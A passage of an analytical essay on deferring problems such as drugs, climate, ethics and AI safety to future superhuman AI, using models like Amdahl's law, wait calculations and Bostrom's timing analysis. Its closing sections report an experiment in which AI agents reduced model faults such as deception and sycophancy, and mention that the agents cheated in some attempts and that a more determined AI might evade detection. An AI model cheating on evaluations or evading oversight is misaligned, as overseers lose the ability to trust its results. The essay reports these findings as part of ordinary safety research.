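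AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes an answer that used to take months of laboratory work. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. Earlier experiments can therefore replace new ones when the new question is similar enough to those already studied.

Kelly doesn't deny that AI will speed up discovery, and he allows that he could be wrong about superhuman AI. His claim is that it won't bring instant progress. The enthusiast who has thought hardest about this objection largely agrees with it. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He then lists five things that would limit what it could do:

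- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and machines move only so fast.
- Data may be missing, as they are in particle physics.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than we can.
- Laws, habits and institutions get in the way. Clinical trials are slow partly for this reason.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

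Yet Amodei expects this AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks intelligence will gradually get around every obstacle except physical law, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish. He also argues that biology depends heavily on a small number of great discoveries, often by the same few people, and that scientists could have made many of them earlier. They knew about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

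The CRISPR example is a good one, because for some of those years researchers seem to have been missing an idea. But it is only one case, and easy to pick out in hindsight. Amodei's forecast depends on how much of biology is like CRISPR and how much is like ageing, where researchers have to wait for their subjects to grow old. He doesn't try to measure this. He also runs a company that sells AI, although that is no argument against his reasoning.

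When an AI helps make a discovery, it can be hard to say how much of the discovery came from thinking. Suppose a laboratory studies a family of enzymes for several years and shares its results with an AI, which then spots a new member of the family. The AI may have had the decisive idea, but the discovery would also have relied on the laboratory's experiments, as Kelly would expect.

### A drug that takes ten years

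Amdahl's law gives a way to calculate how much faster thinking would help. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight years of trials and waiting, so *p* is 0.2. If an AI does the thinking ten times faster, the drug takes 8.2 years. If it thinks infinitely fast, the drug still takes eight, and the whole process is only 1.25 times faster.

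A tenfold speedup like the one Amodei predicts would require the drug to arrive in one year. Even if the thinking were instant, the trials and waiting would have to shrink from eight years to one. Vaccine makers came close to this in 2020. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized it about 11 months later. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, even though governments had removed almost every avoidable delay.

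A more intelligent machine might also shorten trials by finding more effective drugs. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. The Covid trials gave quick answers partly because the vaccines worked so well and the virus was spreading fast. But no trial design could quickly show that a drug adds 20 years to people's lives. Researchers could instead measure a sign of ageing in the blood, but only if they knew that improving it made people live longer, which would itself take many years to find out.

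AI could also help by reducing the number of trials needed for each approved drug. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many new drugs a year, but each drug would still take eight years or more to arrive. Amodei's forecast is about the total amount of progress, so it could come true despite Amdahl's law if thousands of projects ran in parallel, though people who are already ill care more about how long the first drug takes.

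Clinical results so far suggest that AI has improved the early stages of drug development more than the rate at which drugs prove effective. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent had passed, which is roughly the usual rate, though only a handful of drugs had got that far. Designing a safe molecule may be largely a search problem, but predicting whether it will help a patient depends on biology that nobody yet understands.

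The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein to target and to design the molecule, and it says this took 18 months. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, 18 of them on that dose. The timeline also fits Amdahl's law, because Insilico had chosen the molecule by early 2021 and took another four years to reach published trial results.

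Other drugs developed with AI have had mixed results. In December 2025 Takeda reported that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends partly on how the term is defined. Recursion had used AI to pick out a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, but gave up on it earlier that year when longer-term data failed to confirm promising early results.

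### Forecasting chaotic systems

More data doesn't always help much either. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement is off by *δ* at the start and the error grows at a rate *λ*, it reaches *δe*^(*λt*) after a time *t*. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *Δ*, which happens at

*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in measurement precision extends the useful forecast by the same amount of time, (ln 10)/*λ*. If errors double every two days, that is about 6.6 days, and a millionfold gain adds only about 40 days. A machine that could think a billion times faster could not forecast any further ahead unless it also measured more precisely.

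Weather is probably even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added 5 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 10 days. Most meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. AI programs such as Google DeepMind's GenCast have made forecasts within that range better and greatly reduced the computing they need, but they haven't removed the limit.

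A more intelligent machine could often avoid the need for a long forecast. Farmers can plan around how much rain usually falls in June, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next June. In a chaotic system, small pushes have large effects, which can be useful to someone who is able to act on the system. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers sent an old spacecraft to a comet it was not designed to visit, using little fuel and several close passes of the moon. They could do this because they kept measuring and correcting its path.

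### Problems with no general solution

No machine, however intelligent, can solve certain problems. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that could determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it has a proof. As Klainerman explains, a machine can work through all possible proofs in order and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the machine may search forever.

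These theorems are much less of an obstacle than they sound, because they only rule out a single method that solves every case, and particular cases may still be solvable. For decades nobody knew whether the cubes of three whole numbers, positive or negative, could add up to 42. In 2019 Sutherland and Andrew Booker found three such numbers, each 17 digits long, after more than a million hours of computing. People who hope for superhuman AI want it to solve particular problems like this one, and no theorem rules out a machine that keeps solving more of them than we do.

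People can also easily mistake a limit that experts assume for one they have proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles in which a solver must set *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*. Hundreds of papers rely on this assumption, but OpenAI claimed in October that its model had disproved it. The company has asked a group of experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain the result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

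Even if the claim is correct, such puzzles may remain hard. The time to solve them might grow like 2^√*n* instead of 2^*n*, for example. A puzzle with 10,000 switches would still need about 10^30 steps, which would take today's fastest supercomputers tens of thousands of years.

### Coordination and values

Measles has had a cheap and effective vaccine since the 1960s, yet it still kills roughly 100,000 people a year, most of them young children. The research is done, but two doses still have to reach about 95 per cent of children everywhere, including in war zones and in places where parents distrust the vaccine. A superintelligence could plan the deliveries well, but it couldn't make an army stop fighting or a parent accept the vaccine without using force or manipulation.

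An invention can, however, reduce the cooperation needed. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived for another 180 years. It finally disappeared partly because scientists had learned to freeze-dry the vaccine, so health workers could carry it to hot, remote villages without refrigeration. A measles vaccine that people could give themselves with a skin patch might help similarly, and a machine could help design one.

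Computers already solve some coordination problems. Many people want to give a kidney to a relative but have the wrong blood type. Kidney exchange programs search thousands of possible swaps for a set in which every donor gives to a stranger and every relative gets a compatible kidney. This works because everyone gains and has agreed to the rules. Coordination is much harder when somebody benefits from the problem, or when each country would like the others to bear the cost.

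When people disagree about values, they may not agree on what would count as a solution. Klainerman calls it "an absurd ambition" to expect a machine to resolve humanity's moral disagreements. Some moral disputes are partly about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, and better evidence could narrow those. But two people can agree on every fact about assisted dying and still disagree about whether to allow it.

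Group decisions can also run into a mathematical limit. Suppose three council members have to choose whether to build a park, a school or a clinic on an empty lot. Ann ranks the options park, school, clinic; Ben ranks them school, clinic, park; and Cleo ranks them clinic, park, school. Two of the three prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park, so whatever the council builds, a majority would rather have had something else. A more intelligent machine couldn't find the option the majority wants, because there isn't one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options has to give up at least one condition that most people would consider fair or reasonable.

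A clever machine might still find that the lot has room for a clinic with a park on its roof. If all three council members would be happy with that plan, part of their disagreement would be a search problem after all.

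## When waiting for a better tool pays

Claim 5 is a recommendation for deferral, which means leaving a problem unsolved now because people expect a future AI to solve it better or more cheaply. It makes sense to put off ten years of calculations that next year's computer could finish in a week, as long as the computer arrives and nobody suffers in the meantime.

### The 26-month rule

Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when a scientist should wait for a faster computer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), were partly joking, and a footnote says that the paper took two days to write, but the mathematics is sound. They assume that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Suppose that a calculation would take *T* months on a computer bought today. If the scientist waits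 *s* months before buying one, she finishes after

*s* + *T* × 2^(−*s*/18)

months. The first term is the wait, and the second is the time the job takes on the faster machine.

Waiting one month shortens the job by about 3.8 per cent. This saves about 2.3 months on a 60-month job, so the wait is worthwhile, but less than half a month on a 12-month job. A short wait saves as much time as it takes when the job's length, *T*, is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Shorter jobs finish sooner if started at once.

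With a longer job, the scientist should wait until it has shrunk to 26 months. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best wait:

*s* = (18/ln 2) × ln(*T* ln 2/18)

For a 60-month job, the wait that gives the earliest finish is about 22 months. The researcher then computes for 26 months and finishes after about 48, a year earlier than if she had started at once. She could wait nearly 52 months and still finish within 60.

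Some astronomers took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 work on studying stars through their vibrations, cites it when discussing what computer to build next. The research team had already built a parallel computer, but processor speeds quadrupled soon afterwards, so a much smaller machine could then have done the same work.

### Kennedy's wait calculation

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applies the same reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, a ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second would take 12,000 years, and faster ships would overtake it. If ships double in speed every 100 years, the astronomers' formula (with 100 years in place of 18 months) gives a best wait of about 638 years, followed by a journey of 144. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020)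 quotes Kennedy's own figures of about 635 years for the wait and 145 for the journey. A crew that left today would arrive more than 11,000 years later than one that waited.

Kennedy is just as concerned about people who wait too long. As long as ships keep getting faster, every crew can expect a later one to overtake it, so perhaps nobody ever leaves, a problem he calls the incentive trap. Crews can avoid it by using the formula to find the best departure date, because a crew that leaves after that date arrives later than one that leaves on it, even with a faster ship. Kennedy also thinks it is irrational to wait for an unforeseen breakthrough, since growth might slow instead, which could make leaving earlier the better choice.

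People who use AI can fall into the same trap. Next year's model will usually be better than this year's, so someone who puts off a project until AI stops improving may never begin it. Mollick (2024) titled a post on AI timelines *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*.

### What the formula assumes

Both calculations assume that people know how fast the tool will improve, that work done now will be useless later, and that nothing bad will happen while they wait.

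How long to wait depends heavily on how fast the tool improves. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speeds of vehicles, from an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1, had doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, the best wait before leaving for Barnard's Star falls from 638 years to about 137, and waiting is pointless for any journey that already takes less than about 22 years. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and it can't continue for long, because no ship can travel faster than light.

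Computers have had the same problem. *Simulations* (2012) uses the astronomers' formula but warns that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, only projects a past trend forward and will break down one day. *Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory* (2019) reports that growth in computing power has slowed since 2013. If the scientist with the 60-month job waits 22 months to start, but computers double in speed only every 36 months, she finishes after about 61 months, one month later than if she had started at once. A good chance of saving a year is worth risking that delay. But if computers don't improve at all while she waits, she finishes after 82 months.

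Waiting for superhuman AI carries a risk more like that last one. A computer only somewhat faster than today's is still useful, but a problem that needs a superhuman machine stays unsolved until one exists, and forecasts of when that will be differ by decades.

The assumption that present work won't help later is often wrong too. One reader of Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. His later $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours, but he said he would have learned nothing in 1982 if he hadn't written and tested the code. The formula also depends on other customers continuing to buy, because, as he pointed out, the sales that pay for the development of faster computers would collapse if everyone waited for them.

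AI depends on people's work in a similar way. If biologists had stopped measuring protein structures in 1990 because they expected a computer to do it one day, AlphaFold would have had far less data to train on.

People can also improve their methods while they wait for better machines. In the study of signed networks (networks that record both friendly and hostile ties), the fastest program ran 81 to 545 times faster than the fastest 2010 results on the same problems. The study attributed a factor of about 16 to better hardware. So better methods and software, which waiting alone would not have produced, made the problems at least five times faster to solve.

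### A problem that does harm every year

Many of the problems people hope AI will solve do harm every year, whereas an unfinished calculation doesn't hurt anyone. Suppose a problem causes one unit of harm a year until someone solves it, and people who start now, without AI, will solve it in 20 years. A superhuman AI has probability *p* of arriving in year 10, and would solve the problem in two more years. If it doesn't arrive, the people who waited for it start work in year 10 and finish in year 30.

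| Plan | Harm if AI arrives | Harm if it doesn't | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for AI | 12 | 30 | 30 − 18*p* |
| Work now, switch if AI arrives | 12 | 20 | 20 − 8*p* |

Waiting beats working without AI if 30 − 18*p* is less than 20, so *p* must be above 10/18, or about 0.56. If the AI would arrive in year 15 instead of year 10, *p* must be above 0.83. If it would arrive in year 18 or later, waiting can't reduce the harm.

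But almost everyone working on a problem today would use a superhuman AI once it existed, so it is fairer to compare waiting with working now and switching to the AI if it arrives. People who switch do as well as those who waited if the AI arrives, and are ten years ahead if it doesn't. Waiting therefore causes 10(1 − *p*) more expected harm, a difference that disappears only if the AI is certain to arrive. If the early work also helps the AI, for example by supplying data that let it finish in one year instead of two, working now causes less harm even when the AI is certain to arrive.

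All that waiting can gain is the effort saved. Let a year of work cost *c*, measured in the same units as the harm. If the AI arrives, those who waited have saved ten years of work, so the expected saving is 10*pc*. Waiting is better overall only if this exceeds the extra harm, which means that

*c* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

If the AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, waiting pays only if a year of work costs more than a quarter of the harm the problem does in a year. At 50 per cent, the work has to cost more than the whole year's harm.

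Waiting for a better tool clearly makes sense for some problems. An archive might need hundreds of people to transcribe old letters that have sat in boxes for a century, and another few years there will do little harm. Waiting doesn't make sense for measles, because the vaccine is cheap and the disease kills children every year.

The best argument for deferral is that talented people are scarce. A chemist who leaves one problem to AI can work on another that AI is less likely to solve. The good she does there would be lost if she stayed on the first problem, so *c* should include it as well as her salary. But this only applies if she moves to the other problem. Someone who cites future AI to justify cutting a research budget, then spends the money on something less useful, can't count the gain.

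### Lives lost by delaying superintelligence

Some also argue that the harm from waiting is a reason to build the machine sooner. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, delaying it means more people will die of diseases it could have cured.

Bostrom made a much larger version of this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that the stars within reach could support more than 10^23 human lives, and the stars' energy is going to waste while people stay on Earth. Yet he concluded that someone who wants the most happiness in the long run should care about safety far more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes only 1 per cent of it, so it would be worth waiting that long to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

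*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum essay, objects that this reasoning was about risks that would permanently end all intelligent life, such as a massive asteroid. A superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist and might itself spread through space. This strengthens the case for speed only if such a future would be valuable, which many people doubt.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, now reaches a very different result by counting only people already alive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

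His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If the machine has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

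The highest acceptable risk depends much more on whether a machine could nearly abolish ageing, and so give people the 1,400 years, than on how quickly it could do so. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. Slow clinical trials make little difference. Even if the treatments took 20 years to arrive and people kept dying at today's rate until then, survivors of the launch could expect about 865 years on average, and the threshold would still be about 95 per cent.

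Most people who worry about AI want to delay it until it is safer, so Bostrom also asks how long a delay should last. In this model, each year of safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, while about 2.5 per cent of people die. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a twentieth of it in a year. The year's research lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. The people who die during the year had only an even chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths cost half as much, the equivalent of 1.25 points, and the wait is worthwhile. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, his formula gives these results:

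| Share of risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | about 9 years | 32% |
| 20% | about 7 years | 10% |
| 90% | under 2 years | 1% |

In the first row, research does the least to make AI safe, yet the best choice under the model is to launch immediately, because nearly everyone now alive would be dead before the research made much difference. Most of the people who would benefit from a longer wait are not yet born, and the model gives them no weight.

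Bostrom finds that the best wait is usually longer if people value distant years less or are averse to gambling with the life they already have, and shorter if the quality of life after the launch would be better. He also thinks safety research will go fastest once people have the finished system to test, so he favors moving quickly until developers have AGI, then pausing for a few months or years before they deploy it widely. But he warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret programs or less cooperative countries, or could become a permanent ban.

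Other approaches give much lower figures. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AI against the other dangers civilization faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk, which roughly matches Bostrom's figures.

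The mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did so much to establish. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should take that gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

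I think the point about consent is the strongest of these, because it exposes a flaw in the comparison with surgery. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom says that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so no date would suit them all. He also notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die. Read that way, the second row of the table describes killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live for centuries, and few people would agree to that. A defender could reply that sharing a risk equally is different from choosing victims, but that is a moral judgment that isn't part of the calculation.

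In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date. He doesn't present the model as a policy. Clark (2026) leaves out some of this caution when he introduces the paper in *Import AI 445* with the words "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

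Even if Bostrom's figures are right, they are no reason to leave diseases to AI. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die during a year's wait, and ordinary medical research can save some of them before any superintelligence arrives. That research would also give people more time to make the superintelligence safe. Bostrom imagines learning that treatments developed without AGI will slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People could then spend 50 years on AI safety while aging no more than they now do in ten.

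## Climate, ethics and AI safety left to future AI

Hardly anyone proposes that doctors stop treating patients until a superintelligence arrives. Leaving a problem to future AI is more tempting when present efforts are going badly, as with climate change, or when nobody seems clever enough to solve it, as with moral philosophy. Some researchers also want AI to do most of the work of making later AI safe.

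### Schmidt's bet on climate

In October 2024, news sites reported on an AI conference where an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy needs and still keep to its climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, Schmidt replied that we would miss the goals regardless, "because we're not organized to do it". He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Sam Altman goes further in a clip that Horgan (2025) describes in *The Singularity Cult*, saying that once we have a really powerful superintelligence, dealing with climate change won't be particularly difficult.

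Schmidt claimed that limiting AI is a poor way to cut emissions and, more broadly, that the world should count on AI because current climate policy will fail.

The narrow claim is reasonable. Analysts at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, write in RiEnergia that electricity for data centres causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. They think this could reach 500 million tonnes in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly, or about 1.5 per cent of energy-related emissions. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports an IEA estimate that wide use of existing AI tools, for jobs such as finding methane leaks and fitting wind and solar power into the grid, could save about 5 per cent of those emissions in 2035. On these figures, freezing data centres at their present level would avoid about 1 per cent of emissions in 2035,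 and the tools would save as much if they delivered a fifth of the estimated saving.

But the tools already exist, so the saving may not depend on building many more data centres. However, the IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that there is currently no momentum that would ensure wide adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Companies often lack the data or the skilled staff, and other changes could offset some of the savings, for example if cheap driverless cars drew people away from trains and buses. In May 2026, Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reported that the energy sector was adopting these tools too slowly to keep up with the growth of data centres.

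Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while world electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Each AI task needs less and less energy, but more people are using AI, and for more demanding work. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects data centres to use about 950 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity, up from 485 billion in 2025.

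Saving 5 per cent of emissions leaves 95 per cent in place, so the broad claim requires a future AI that can do much more than today's tools. Waiting for it would be expensive, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, and the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes brings about 0.45°C of warming. Ten years at today's rate therefore adds about 0.18°C. Even if a superintelligence then stopped all emissions overnight, undoing that warming would mean removing roughly 400 billion tonnes from the air. At $100 a tonne, which is below today's price for capturing carbon dioxide from the air by machine, this would cost $40 trillion.

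A cleverer machine could lower the price, but only down to a physical limit. Separating out a gas that makes up a fraction *x* of the air takes at least

*RT* ln(1/*x*)

of energy per mole, where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. For carbon dioxide, at about 0.042 per cent of the air, that is some 0.44 billion joules a tonne. For 400 billion tonnes it comes to about 1.8 × 10^20 joules, more than a quarter of the energy the world uses in a year. Physics allows the clean-up, but not for nothing.

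Schmidt's reason for pessimism also counts against his bet. If we will miss the goals because we are badly organized, the main obstacle is coordination, not a lack of ideas. His best reply is that an invention can reduce the need for coordination, as freeze-dried vaccine did with smallpox. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, and many countries now install them to save money, whatever they think of climate treaties. An AI that designed a much cheaper battery could help in the same way. That possibility is a good reason to use AI in energy research, but it doesn't justify installing fewer solar panels in the meantime.

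In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies building AI. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* accuses him of excusing the industry's rising emissions. Schmidt's financial stake doesn't make him wrong, but estimates from the IEA, which doesn't sell AI, support only his narrow claim.

### Whether a promised remedy weakens effort

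Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the tendency of insured people to take less care. Climate researchers have long worried that, similarly, people might put less effort into cutting emissions if they expect geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere, to cool the planet.

Experiments have given mixed results. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues reported on more than 650 people in Germany who could use money from the study to offset carbon emissions. Those who had just learned about the reflective particles offset more than those who hadn't, apparently because the idea alarmed them. In 2019 Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that Americans who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions. A text that presented it as one partial solution among others had a much weaker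 effect.

Altman's remark resembles the "major solution" text and is more reassuring than a plan to dim the sun, so the promise of superintelligence may well weaken effort on climate change. But these experiments weren't about AI. Their participants were also individuals who had just read a short text, while companies and governments make most decisions about power stations and carbon taxes.

### Philosophy with a deadline

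The case for waiting for future AI is stronger for moral questions in one respect. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what makes a life go well, so waiting another twenty years may do little harm.

Bostrom makes this case in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He reasons that a discovery is valuable mainly because people get the answer earlier than they otherwise would. If a superintelligence would settle an ancient question in 2050, a philosopher who settles it in 2045 gives the world the answer five years earlier. Bostrom therefore suggests that talented philosophers and mathematicians postpone some of the eternal questions and work on ensuring we have competent successors to answer them. The deadline applies to questions we have to answer before those successors exist.

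In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to hand moral questions over to AI. He argued that the first superintelligence should work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Its programmers should not build in their own moral views, he argued, because those views may be as mistaken as Aristotle's defense of slavery.

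Yudkowsky explains the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help gives him box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known. Yudkowsky's machine would do the same for everyone. It would predict how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge and reflection, and act on the wishes that these improved versions of us share. Where they disagreed, it would mostly hold back, because Yudkowsky wanted it to need more agreement to act than to refrain.

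The usual objection is that people have to make moral judgements before they can build such a machine. Someone has to decide whose wishes count. If only living people count, farm animals matter only as much as people would want them to on reflection. If the animals' own wishes count too, the machine might well end meat-eating, because farmers kill more than 80 billion land animals a year. Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. If one person wishes she had stronger faith and another wishes he were more sceptical, becoming more like the people they wish to be could make them disagree more. Holding back isn't neutral either, because if the machine does nothing about assisted dying, the present law stays in force.

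The objection shows that we can't hand over all of ethics to AI, though we may be able to hand over much of it. People choose judges for their fairness, patience and knowledge of the law, without deciding every future case themselves. Similarly, we might recognize a good moral adviser without already knowing its conclusions.

It is harder to know when to believe an AI's ethical advice. If an AI concluded that something we find monstrous is right, it might have made a moral discovery, as the first opponents of slavery did, or it might be faulty, and we could not find out which by experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) suggests that an AI could build a record on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and that we might then trust it on more controversial subjects. Such a record would be a good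 reason to believe the AI's predictions about a law's effects, but a much weaker reason to believe its judgment of whether those effects were good.

AI companies can't wait for a wiser AI to decide how their systems should behave, because the systems they already sell need instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president, and then receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide in advance how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic already make many such decisions in the long documents they publish about how their models should behave.

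### Letting AI do the safety research

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defends a plan to leave much of this work to AI. He worries that AI could speed up AI development while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers.

The plan's first goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith thinks this is a better target than a safe superintelligence because it is no harder to build and may be easier. If people can build the automated researcher but can't build a safe superintelligence unaided, they would need the researcher's help to build one.

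The plan seems circular, because people would need to know that an AI was safe before they trusted its research on how to make AI safe. Defenders reply that people can build trust in steps, by checking an AI weak enough for them to understand, then using it to help test a slightly stronger one, and so on. Carlsmith adds that people can start with research they can check by experiment, and use it to improve their methods for checking the rest. He also argues that people can build an AI that does physics without knowing much physics themselves, and that the same may be true of the more philosophical parts of alignment.

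This answers the charge of circularity, but any step can still fail. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being sound and nobody catches the failures, the chance that ten steps in a row are all sound is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent.

### The experiment of August 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested an early step towards leaving AI safety to AI. They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to tricks that get round safety rules. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model.

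Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code, and then the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault and posted the score for the other agents to see. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model, and the researchers threw out any method that made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

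The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, a model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test would get 0.5. The researchers combined the test scores by taking their geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, but scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3, and a single test with no improvement makes the combined score zero.

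The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each one, their top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one test to work on, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well by luck. The agents were much cheaper, though, at roughly $4 an hour against the $150 that the researchers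 paid people.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit for the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is a small example of one AI helping to make a stronger one safe. But people had chosen the faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and Kirchner also work with Anthropic, which makes both models, so other laboratories should repeat the trial.

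The agents could make progress only where somebody already had a way of measuring the fault, which is why the word "well-characterized" in the paper's title matters. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they warn that some faults may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, though none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, as a more determined AI might.

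### Errors that nobody catches

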